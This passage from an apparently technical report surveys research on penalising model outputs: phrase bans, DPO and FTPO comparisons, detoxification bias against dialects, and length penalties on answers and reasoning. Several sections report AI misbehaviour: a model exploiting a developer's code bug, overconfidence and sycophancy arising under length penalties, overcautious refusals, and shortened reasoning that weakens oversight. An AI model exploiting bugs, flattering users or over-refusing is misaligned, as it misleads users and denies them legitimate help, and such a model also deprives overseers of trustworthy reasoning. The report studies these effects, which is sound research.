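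Ordinary preference data also contains near-duplicates. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found a pair in a widely used dataset in which both answers were "Female." For 71% of the pairs they tested, a small step that made the rejected answer less likely would also have made the preferred one less likely. Their remedy gives the rejected answer less weight, which keeps the preferred answer more likely but makes the model slightly worse at separating good answers from bad ones.

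### When penalties help

Penalising a model's mistakes can also work very well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems by penalising its wrong answers, without rewarding its right ones. The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems that each version solved in one attempt, and at least once in 256 attempts.

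| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Penalties for wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| GRPO, with both | 76.3 | 95.5 |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy and kept the model's full range of solutions. Training with rewards alone narrowed that range because it concentrated probability on whichever right answers the model found first.

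In their analysis, a penalty raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, the same rule that produced the squeezing in the four-word example. This was useful here for two reasons. The model generated its own answers, so a mistake received fewer penalties as it became rarer, and none once it had disappeared. The model was also already fairly good at mathematics, so the most likely alternative to a mistake was often right. A phrase penalty may lack this second advantage. If it removes "probably", the model will use another word that was already likely, which may be less accurate.

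Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, dispute how far the squeezing effect explains a whole training run. They took the finished model's responses and measured whether the penalties at each stage of training had pushed the model towards or away from them. When training consisted only of penalties, the penalties pushed towards those responses throughout. In GRPO and a related method, PPO, penalties mostly pushed away from them and offset the rewards.

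In DPO, on prompts like those used in training, the preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final responses. On a separate set of prompts, the penalties at first pushed the model away from its final responses and later pushed it towards them. Removing the penalties early in training made the model's answers worse, so even a push away from the final responses can be useful.

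The squeezing effect is therefore a good guide to what a single training step will do, but a poor one to where a long run with several rewards will end. The DPO results also suggest that penalties can affect a model's responses to unfamiliar prompts differently from its responses to familiar ones, so testing only on prompts like those used in training could miss this difference.

### Learning from text that appears only as a bad example

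Training has to process a text to penalise it, and the model may memorise the text to avoid producing it. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model can later output text it learned this way. The test used Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and passwords of 16 tokens, with each token drawn from a set of 26.

Roger first trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then used DPO to train it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 particular ones, each of which appeared 60 times, always as the rejected answer. In the last stage, the model learned to write 95% of these rejected passwords after the word "reverse", while the earlier training continued. The other 5% still appeared only as rejected answers.

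Those held-out passwords also became more likely after "reverse". Across eight runs, their likelihood averaged 13% above that of random guessing, while random passwords did not become more likely. The model had memorised the penalised passwords and, to a small extent, had learned to write them when prompted to do the reverse of its usual behaviour.

The effect is small. A 13% improvement on random guessing still almost never produces a complete 16-token password. The effect also required a contrived set-up, with half of the network's layers frozen during part of the training and two distinct prompt words. It appeared only in some models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the penalised ones. Roger measured it at the point in the last stage when the held-out passwords were most likely, and describes the experiment as a worst-case toy setting.

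This risk hardly matters for a common phrase such as "I think", which the model already knew, but it matters more when the penalised text contains something new. Roger's example is a model that finds and exploits an unknown bug in its developer's code. If the developer penalises that response, the model may learn not to exploit the bug, but it may also remember how the bug works.

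## What happens when lists of words and phrases are penalised?

Developers who dislike a model's verbal habits often start by listing the words they want it to use less. The mechanisms in the previous section suggest that penalising those words could also damage the rest of the model's writing. Experiments confirm this for some training methods, but other methods suppress thousands of phrases with little measured harm.

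### An early penalty for repeated words

Around 2019, language models often got stuck repeating themselves. Welleck and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). At each position in a text, their method raises the probability of the correct next token, as ordinary training does, but also lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, usually ones that have already appeared. Each unwanted token c adds this amount to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

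$$-\log(1 - p(c))$$

The loss is 0.69 when the token has a probability of 50%, and 0.01 when it has a probability of 1%. One training step lowers the token's logit by the step size times p(c), so the update shrinks as the token becomes rarer. In the earlier example with "probably", the update was proportional to 1 − p, so it grew as the word became rarer.

*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes another version that Welleck and colleagues proposed for longer stretches of text. The model continues a text, and training penalises each token in a repeated phrase. These updates alternate with ordinary training. But neither penalty determines which words replace the unwanted ones, which helps explain the stray question marks in the earlier test on toxic replies.

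### How Antislop finds overused phrases

Paech and colleagues worked with much longer lists. They had each model write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit. They divided the frequency of each word and short phrase by its frequency in human writing, using general word counts, Reddit fiction and out-of-copyright books. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, wrote "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The phrase "heart hammered ribs" ("heart hammered against his ribs" without the small words) was 1,192 times as common in its stories as in human writing.

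Many of the overused words are ordinary ones. When Paech and colleagues listed the 120 most overused words for each of 67 models, "flickered" appeared on 98.5% of the lists, "nodded" on 73% and "whispered" on 69%. Their published settings for a list of 2,000 patterns specify 1,000 single words and 1,000 phrases of two or three words. All but 80 of the single words also occur in the human texts. Training therefore has to discourage words that people also use, in the places where the model most strongly prefers them.

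### How final token preference optimisation works

Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) makes the first token of a banned phrase (the rejected token) less likely relative to several plausible replacements (the accepted tokens), as in the earlier example with "Elara".

For each accepted token c, let Δ be its logit minus that of the rejected token. Training reduces

$$\frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m} \text{, limited to between 0 and 1}$$

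where m is a margin, set to 2 by default. Suppose "Nadia" starts one point below "Elara". Its weight is 1 and its term in the loss is about 3.05. When "Nadia" is one point ahead, its weight is only 0.5. At two points ahead the weight reaches zero and this part of the loss switches off. "Nadia" is then about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara", which the model can still write.

Two more terms keep the logits close to their original values. The first lets the logits of the rejected and accepted tokens each move by up to half a point without penalty, then applies a penalty that grows with the square of any further movement. The second penalises any movement in the logits of the rest of the vocabulary, and the average of these penalties has eight times the weight of the first term in the published settings.

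The second anchor preserves part of the ideal policy from earlier in the report. If the logits of "castle" and "forest" don't move, the odds between those two words don't change, however far the logit of "Elara" falls. Paech and colleagues say a KL penalty would work less well here. Lowering the logit of a common token raises the probabilities of all the others, and a KL penalty would then push on unrelated logits to compensate.

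### One set of lists, four methods

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with FTPO and with DPO on identical pairs, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. The table compares the trained models with the original. GSM8K consists of school maths problems and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Word variety is an average of several measures of vocabulary, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

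| Training | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Word variety | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0% | 56.5% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
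| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1% | 54.9% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% | 57.1% |

FTPO removed more of the listed patterns than DPO at every list length and did much less damage. With 8,000 patterns, DPO lowered the writing score by 13 points and nearly halved the score for long stories, while FTPO barely changed either.

FTPO may still have done some harm, since the MMLU score fell by about three points with 2,000 patterns, although it didn't fall with 8,000. Oddly, the DPO models also scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K with longer lists. Their writing was worse with longer lists, so a developer who looked only at those two tests would have chosen the DPO model that wrote worst.

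It isn't clear why a shorter list would lead to a greater loss of knowledge, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of this. There was also no control model trained on harmless pairs, so some of the losses could come from the extra training rather than the list. The comparison between FTPO and DPO is more reliable because both used the same pairs.

The other two methods, which don't change the model's weights, produced the best and the worst writing. The backtracking sampler removed every listed pattern and slightly improved the writing score. Simple token banning, which also blocks unlisted words that begin with the same token, made the model unusable with only 2,000 patterns. With 8,000, the model's writing score fell to 28 out of 100, and its text was full of repetition and spelling errors. Paech and colleagues give no GSM8K or MMLU results for either method.

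They also tried FTPO on two other models with lists of 1,000 patterns. It removed 89% of the patterns from Mistral-Small's writing without a notable loss on any test. Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged by the training and tended to repeat itself, so they trained only its final layer, and this removed 66%.

All the writing scores came from other AI models. GPT-5 judged writing quality, giving most of its marks for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency and repetition. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the long stories, which run to about 30,000 tokens. AI models are good at detecting broken text, but their scores are weaker evidence that people would enjoy the stories, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to check them. The tests did not cover honesty, calibration or general conduct, which would matter more if the list included hedging words, as a later section discusses.

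Lower word variety is not always a loss. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured how many of a model's outputs were both usable and different in meaning. Models trained on preferences, especially with reinforcement learning, often scored lower on ordinary measures of variety but produced more of these outputs. In the DPO models, the fall in word variety probably was a loss, because the quality of their writing fell at the same time.

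### Why one method did more harm than another

The safeguards in FTPO's loss explain its advantage better than single-token training does, since DPO used the same single-token pairs. Paech and colleagues changed the safeguards one at a time. The results below are ordered by how far each version lowered the rejected token's logit, relative to the average change in unrelated logits.

| Version of FTPO | Relative fall in rejected logit | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality |
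|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger anchor on rejected and accepted tokens | 1.6 | 56% | 69.7 |
| Default | 3.7 | 85% | 67.9 |
| No anchor on those tokens | 5.1 | 95% | 39.7 |
| Margin effectively switched off | 6.7 | 98% | 19.6 |

A relative fall of 3.7 points cuts the rejected token's probability relative to a typical unrelated token by a factor of about 40, and a fall of 6.7 points cuts it by a factor of about 800. The larger fall removed only another 14% of the listed patterns but left the model repeating single words. FTPO without its margin was therefore more destructive than DPO, and most of the harm came from pushing for the last few percentage points of suppression.

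DPO has no margin at which it stops pushing the accepted and rejected tokens apart. In another test, a model trained with DPO kept writing well until it preferred the accepted token in about 40% of the training pairs, and then its writing got sharply worse. With FTPO, the model could reach nearly 100% with little damage to its writing. Likelihood displacement may also contribute to the damage from DPO, because the rejected and accepted tokens are often similar. For example, both may be characters' names.

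DPO harms writing quality much less under a stronger constraint. With β raised from 0.1 to 1, it lowered quality by less than 1% on a list of 1,000 patterns, but removed only 75% of them. FTPO removed 94% with similarly little harm, so it offers a better trade-off between suppression and quality.

FTPO's published settings also discard any training example with fewer than four accepted tokens. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, hardly any word except "tapestry" can follow "The art of", so that use of the word wouldn't become a training example. A penalty subtracted from the reward for a whole response would penalise the essay for staying on its subject. Paech and colleagues didn't test that kind of penalty, so their good results with FTPO are no evidence that it would be safe.

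### What takes the place of a banned word

The suppression rates above count only patterns on the list. If a model stops using "Elara" but names every heroine "Flora" instead, its suppression rate is perfect even though its stories are as repetitive as before.

Outside researchers found some replacement of this kind. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) compared about 200 stories from Gemma 3 27B with about 200 from a version trained by FTPO. "Elara", which the original model used 42 times, dropped out of the three most common names, and "Flora" entered with 15 uses. But the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell by about half, from 9.1% to 4.4%. Paech and colleagues also found that their FTPO version of Gemma-3-12B was closer to human authors in its most overused words and phrases than any other model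 they tested. Both results suggest that replacement was only partial.

Replacement was more obvious when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common character names in the prompt, without any training. Averaged over 19 models, the chance that two characters shared one of the banned names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the chance that they shared some other name rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. The names also became stranger. The share that appear in official lists of given names dropped from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom named its characters before the ban, began calling them "Zorvath" and "Zephyrine" and became more repetitive. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that banning "shimmer" would likewise make models use "glimmer" more, but they haven't tested this.

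A model can also keep the banned word and change its form. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model to translate from English into Czech while avoiding words listed alongside each sentence. Only 9% of the listed words appeared in exactly the banned form, but counting other grammatical forms of the same words raised the figure to 34%. In one sentence the model replaced "diskusi" with "diskuzi", a different spelling of the same word. Czech words have many endings, so such changes are probably less common in English.

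Listing word stems instead of full words narrowed the gap between the two figures from 25 percentage points to 17, but it also made the translations worse and let more of the banned words through in total. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, describes a strict filter that blocks every token related to a forbidden word's stem. The filter forces the model to find a synonym or a longer description, but it sometimes blocks suitable words that only share a root with the forbidden one.

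### Which habits remain in recent models?

Some notorious words have become less of a problem. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 112 everyday writing tasks and sampled up to ten answers to each. It compared the answers with emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages that people wrote before ChatGPT. The median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did.

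Other habits were still strong. Models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with at most 0.04 in the human texts, though part of that gap may reflect what people could easily type at the time. Judging by the scores, the median model also began just over half of its answers to a typical task with the same five words, and Mistral Large did so in about 92% of its answers.

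We would expect this if developers had removed well-known words one by one and left broader habits alone. But Roongta and colleagues, who work for a company that makes an AI email client, did not examine how the models were trained, so the cause could be something else, such as newer training data. They also didn't test fiction, where models still overuse some familiar choices. In the English stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected in 2026, 18% of named characters were called Elara.

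### When the penalty falls on a dialect

A list or classifier can also pick out the language of a particular group. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) describe a case of this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They used four methods to try to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. One trained it further on harmless comments, and the other three steered or filtered its text during generation.

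All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the model worse at continuing harmless text, especially in African-American English. Human judges found that fluency, style and relevance fell more when the model continued tweets in that dialect than when it continued equivalent tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the comparison dialect. One steering method doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

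Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels that defined toxicity. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistook it for abuse. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" also appeared often in abusive comments because abusers target those groups. A model trained to avoid text labelled toxic therefore also learned to avoid the dialect and the identity words. Stronger detoxification made this correlated change worse.

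Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, where they trained models from scratch on web pages after removing those that a classifier scored as toxic. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the pages. Toxicity fell, but the models became disproportionately worse at modelling text by and about marginalised groups, including positive text. When the classifier still gave the detoxified models' text a high toxicity score, human raters often disagreed, so further filtering would have targeted much that people considered harmless.

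Neither study used an output-level penalty, but a penalty based on the same biased labels would encourage the same avoidance. Lists of overused phrases carry a related risk, because a word that is ordinary in one dialect but rare in the human texts used for comparison could be mistaken for one the model overuses. Paech and colleagues warn that their method could suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles. They did not measure this effect, but they recommend that a person review each list before use, which is possible because the lists are readable.

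## What happens when answers are made shorter?

A length penalty applies equally to every token, whether it belongs to a hedge, a repeated point or the fact the user asked for, so the model can reduce the penalty by dropping any of them. Developers use these penalties because RLHF often makes answers much longer, which raises costs and takes up readers' time without necessarily making the answers better.

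### How length came to stand in for quality

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B on three tasks with PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning method for RLHF. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in dialogue. Rewards rose too, but often because the answers were longer. Among answers of similar length, the gain in reward was 2% of the overall gain on general questions, 27% in dialogue and 53% on technical questions.

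They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{\text{target length}} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred each version's answers to those of the model before RLHF.

| Task | Trained on a reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight answers, no RLHF |
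|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Rewarding only length reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement, but it changed more than the length of the answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model did worse, even though those answers were longer than the trained model's on general questions and in dialogue. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the KL penalty, the win rates fell to 53%, 58% and 51%. Penalising length might therefore remove useful detail.

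The bias toward longer answers starts small in the preference data. In the dialogue data that Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Reward models exaggerate this difference unevenly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that scores rise steeply with length among short answers, then level off and sometimes dip. A fixed penalty per token doesn't match this curve, so it can correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

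Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). The oldest reward model chose the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy, while several newer models chose it less often when it was wordy. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and appear to have overcorrected. A developer who adds a length penalty to such a reward model may be penalising length twice.

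### Early corrections

Singhal and colleagues also tried adding a length penalty to the reward. Training failed on general and technical questions because the reward never rose. In dialogue, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers to those from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into its loss. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, their version minimises

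$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} + \alpha\,(|y^+| - |y^-|)\right)$$

where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. Suppose the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer and α is 0.01. The last term is then 0.5, so length already accounts for part of the preference and training pushes the two answers apart less strongly. When the preferred answer is shorter, training pushes harder.

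Ordinary DPO made a 2.8-billion-parameter model write answers about twice as long as those in its training data. The new loss kept answers much closer in length to those the model wrote before DPO. GPT-4 judged the dialogue answers slightly better and the summaries slightly worse, and Park and colleagues considered neither change statistically significant. But Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the drop in win rate for one group of summaries, from about 56% to 45%, is too large to be chance.

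These studies used a model to pick the better answer. They didn't test whether the shorter answers were as accurate, or whether the trained model's confidence still matched its accuracy.

### A length penalty with a control

Lamparth and colleagues tested both in the GRPO experiment introduced earlier, which deducted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on general requests, with answers capped at 256 tokens. At λ = 8, cutting 12.5 tokens raised the reward as much as a one-point increase in the reward model's score.

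To measure confidence, they used a method from *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in which the model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is right in a single response. They applied it to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The separation score in the table is the probability that the model stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. MMLU is the multiple-choice test described earlier.

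| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers abandoned under pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

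With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with none, and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same. But the model got many more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence.

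The last row measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, as the share of initially right answers that became wrong after the user questioned them. The penalty had no statistically significant effect on this share. It was already 65% for the original model, which left limited room for an increase.

As the first section explained, the runs at λ = 0, which used RLHF without a length penalty, rule out RLHF itself as the cause of the lost accuracy. They also rule it out as the cause of any change in calibration, since stated confidence and calibration error stayed almost unchanged. RLHF could have damaged calibration, as Tian and colleagues found that it generally made the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a worse guide to accuracy. The strongest penalty made answers 22 tokens shorter than the original model's, but RLHF alone had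 made them 12 tokens longer, so the penalty itself removed 34 tokens.

The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the four runs at λ = 8 varied a lot. The 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52, and its upper end is just below the λ = 0 interval of 0.53 to 0.58. At λ = 4 the interval is 0.47 to 0.57, so the apparent drop there could be chance. The experiment also used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues didn't have people or a judge model compare the overall quality of the answers, so some users might have preferred the shorter ones.

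### Why did accuracy fall?

Reward models tend to favour confidence as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that once the penalty meant long answers no longer raised the score, training pushed the model towards sounding sure instead, a shift they call *reward bias substitution*. A length penalty also discourages expressions of doubt in particular, because hedging takes up space and models can write longer answers when they are uncertain.

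Fein and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested five reward models, including the one used in the GRPO experiment, and all five scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The hedge was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which adds about nine tokens. At λ = 8, the length penalty would subtract another 0.72 points for those tokens, so the reward model and the length penalty both push the model to drop the hedge.

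This accounts for the rise in confidence better than for the fall in accuracy, because a model can learn to sound sure without forgetting any facts. Lamparth and colleagues also haven't shown that the trained models relied more on confidence to earn reward. They predict that the reward model would give higher scores to more confident answers when comparing answers of equal length to the same prompt, but they didn't test this.

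A rival explanation is that shorter answers leave less room to recall a fact or qualify a claim. For example, writing a few sentences about a film may help a model produce the director's name. But the trivia test called for only a guess and a probability from every version of the model, with no separate reasoning step. The penalty could therefore have removed little useful text, unless the other versions wrote more than the format called for. That remains possible, because Lamparth and colleagues measured length on general requests, not on the trivia questions.

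The penalty could also have changed how the model answers even when there is no need to save space. For example, it may have learned to give the first short answer it finds. This would fit the MMLU result, because picking one of four options doesn't require the model to produce a name from memory. Having the penalised model write a paragraph about each trivia question before answering could test this. If its accuracy recovered, the model still had the facts and the penalty had only made them harder to retrieve.

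The model may also have refused to answer more often, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure refusals but think an increase is unlikely, and the rise in stated confidence seems to support that view. But they also cite a study by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a similar length penalty became overcautious and refused too often. That study didn't compare refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty, so it can't show that the penalty caused them.

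The experiment therefore doesn't establish how the penalty made the model less accurate.

### Are shorter answers more sycophantic?

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers from eight models, which other researchers had collected. The models were responding to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The analysis included only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A judge model had labelled each answer by whether it endorsed the poster's actions.

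Answers that endorsed the post's author were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for model and post. The pattern held in six of the eight models. But when the same models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, siding with the author was not reliably linked to the length of their full answers.

This is a correlation, since nobody changed the length of the answers to see what happened. Agreeable answers may be shorter because it takes fewer words to say that someone did nothing wrong than to explain what they did wrong and how the other person might feel. If so, making answers shorter may not make models more agreeable.

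A correlation can still matter for training. At roughly four characters per token, a difference of 124.5 characters is about 31 tokens, which at λ = 8 would give the endorsing answer an advantage of about 2.5 points. As in the earlier example with hedges, penalising a feature makes answers without it more common, along with any other traits those answers share. If a model's short answers to a post tend to take the author's side, a length penalty should make it take the author's side more often.

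The GRPO experiment found no clear sign of this, but it measured a different kind of sycophancy, which was whether the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues that found the opposite link, in which a model trained to exploit a reward model's bias towards long answers also became more sycophantic. A developer who adds a length penalty would therefore need to measure sycophancy directly.

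### Can a better penalty avoid the damage?

One option is to correct the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues took the difference between a reward model's average hidden representations of long and short answers, and removed that direction from the representations before the model computed a score. Lamparth and colleagues tried this correction on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 answers. After adjusting for length, they found that a judge preferred the answers picked with the correction for four of the reward models and those picked without it for the fifth. They didn't check whether the answers picked with the correction were more confident.

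*Group relative reward rescaling* keeps the penalty but changes how it combines with quality. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They argue that subtracting a penalty creates a shortcut, because the model can earn more by writing less even when its answer is bad. Their method multiplies the quality score instead:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{quality} \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \cdot \dfrac{\text{length of this answer}}{\text{average length in the group}}}$$

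The invented example below compares the two approaches for a group of four answers averaging 200 tokens. The subtracted penalty is 0.1 points per 100 tokens, and α is 0.33.

| Answer | Quality | Tokens | After subtraction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 0.9 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Good and short | 0.9 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Poor and long | 0.1 | 300 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| Poor and short | 0.1 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

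With subtraction, writing 200 fewer tokens adds 0.20 points whether the answer is good or poor. With rescaling, it adds 0.17 points for a good answer and only 0.02 for a poor one, so a poor answer gains much more from improving than from getting shorter. Dividing by the group's average length also reduces the penalty for long answers to questions that need them.

Li and colleagues choose the penalty strength, α, in a short trial at the start of training. They pick the largest value at which an answer of average length and the highest quality in its group would almost always score at least the group's average. For chat this gave an α of 0.00133, which lowers the reward of an answer twice the average length by about 0.27%. Such a small penalty can still matter because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group. When the answers are about equally good, that spread is small, so small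 differences in length can determine which ones training makes more likely.

They trained two Qwen3 models with the same reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are chat tests in which a judge model compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Unlike the Arena-Hard scores, the AlpacaEval scores below are adjusted for length.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
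|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| With rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| With rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's Arena-Hard answers. Rescaling kept them at almost their original length and still produced a slightly higher score. This is strong evidence that chat scores can improve without longer answers, especially because judge models tend to score longer answers higher and the Arena-Hard scores don't correct for this.

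Li and colleagues used only judge models to test the chat models, and didn't measure stated confidence or factual recall, so their results aren't evidence that the method avoids the side effects seen in the GRPO experiment with Llama. They did measure accuracy in maths and coding, but in separately trained models where the concern was the length of the reasoning, which the next section covers.

In one experiment, rescaling mainly stopped answers from growing, while in the other, the strongest penalty made the Llama model's answers 11% shorter than before training. At λ = 4, the Llama model's answers stayed close to their original length, and the loss of trivia accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Preventing growth may be safer than forcing answers below their original length, but neither study tested this directly.

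## What happens when the model's reasoning is made shorter?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and developers can penalise the length of that reasoning as well as the length of the answer. The reasoning is often very long. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote about 5,600 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and about 15,500 on the harder AIME competition. Longer reasoning costs more and takes longer to generate. Models also write long reasoning for trivial questions, which *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) calls overthinking, and the extra length doesn't consistently improve their answers.

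People also read the reasoning to check on the model. A doctor may want to know which of a patient's details led to a diagnosis, and a developer may want to know whether the model agreed with a user only to please them. Shorter reasoning could leave out this information. A length penalty at least doesn't target the content of the reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives reasons to avoid penalising content, since doing so can change what the model writes in its reasoning more than how it behaves.

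### Three rules for shortening reasoning

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three rules that each give one point for a correct answer but treat length differently.

ThinkPrune, by Hou and colleagues, cuts the response off after a fixed number of tokens and gives a reward only if the correct answer appears before the cut.

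*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) states a target length in the prompt, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", and subtracts 0.0003 points for every token above or below it. A response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3 points.

The group length penalty, which came from the developers of the Kimi models, compares each response with the others sampled for the same problem:

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest length}}{\text{longest length} - \text{shortest length}}$$

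A correct response earns 1 + βλ, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong response loses points if λ is negative but gains nothing if it is positive, so the model can't earn points for a short wrong answer.

The table applies the three rules to five invented responses, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, a target of 2,000 and β = 1.

| Response | Hard limit | Stated target | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
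| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

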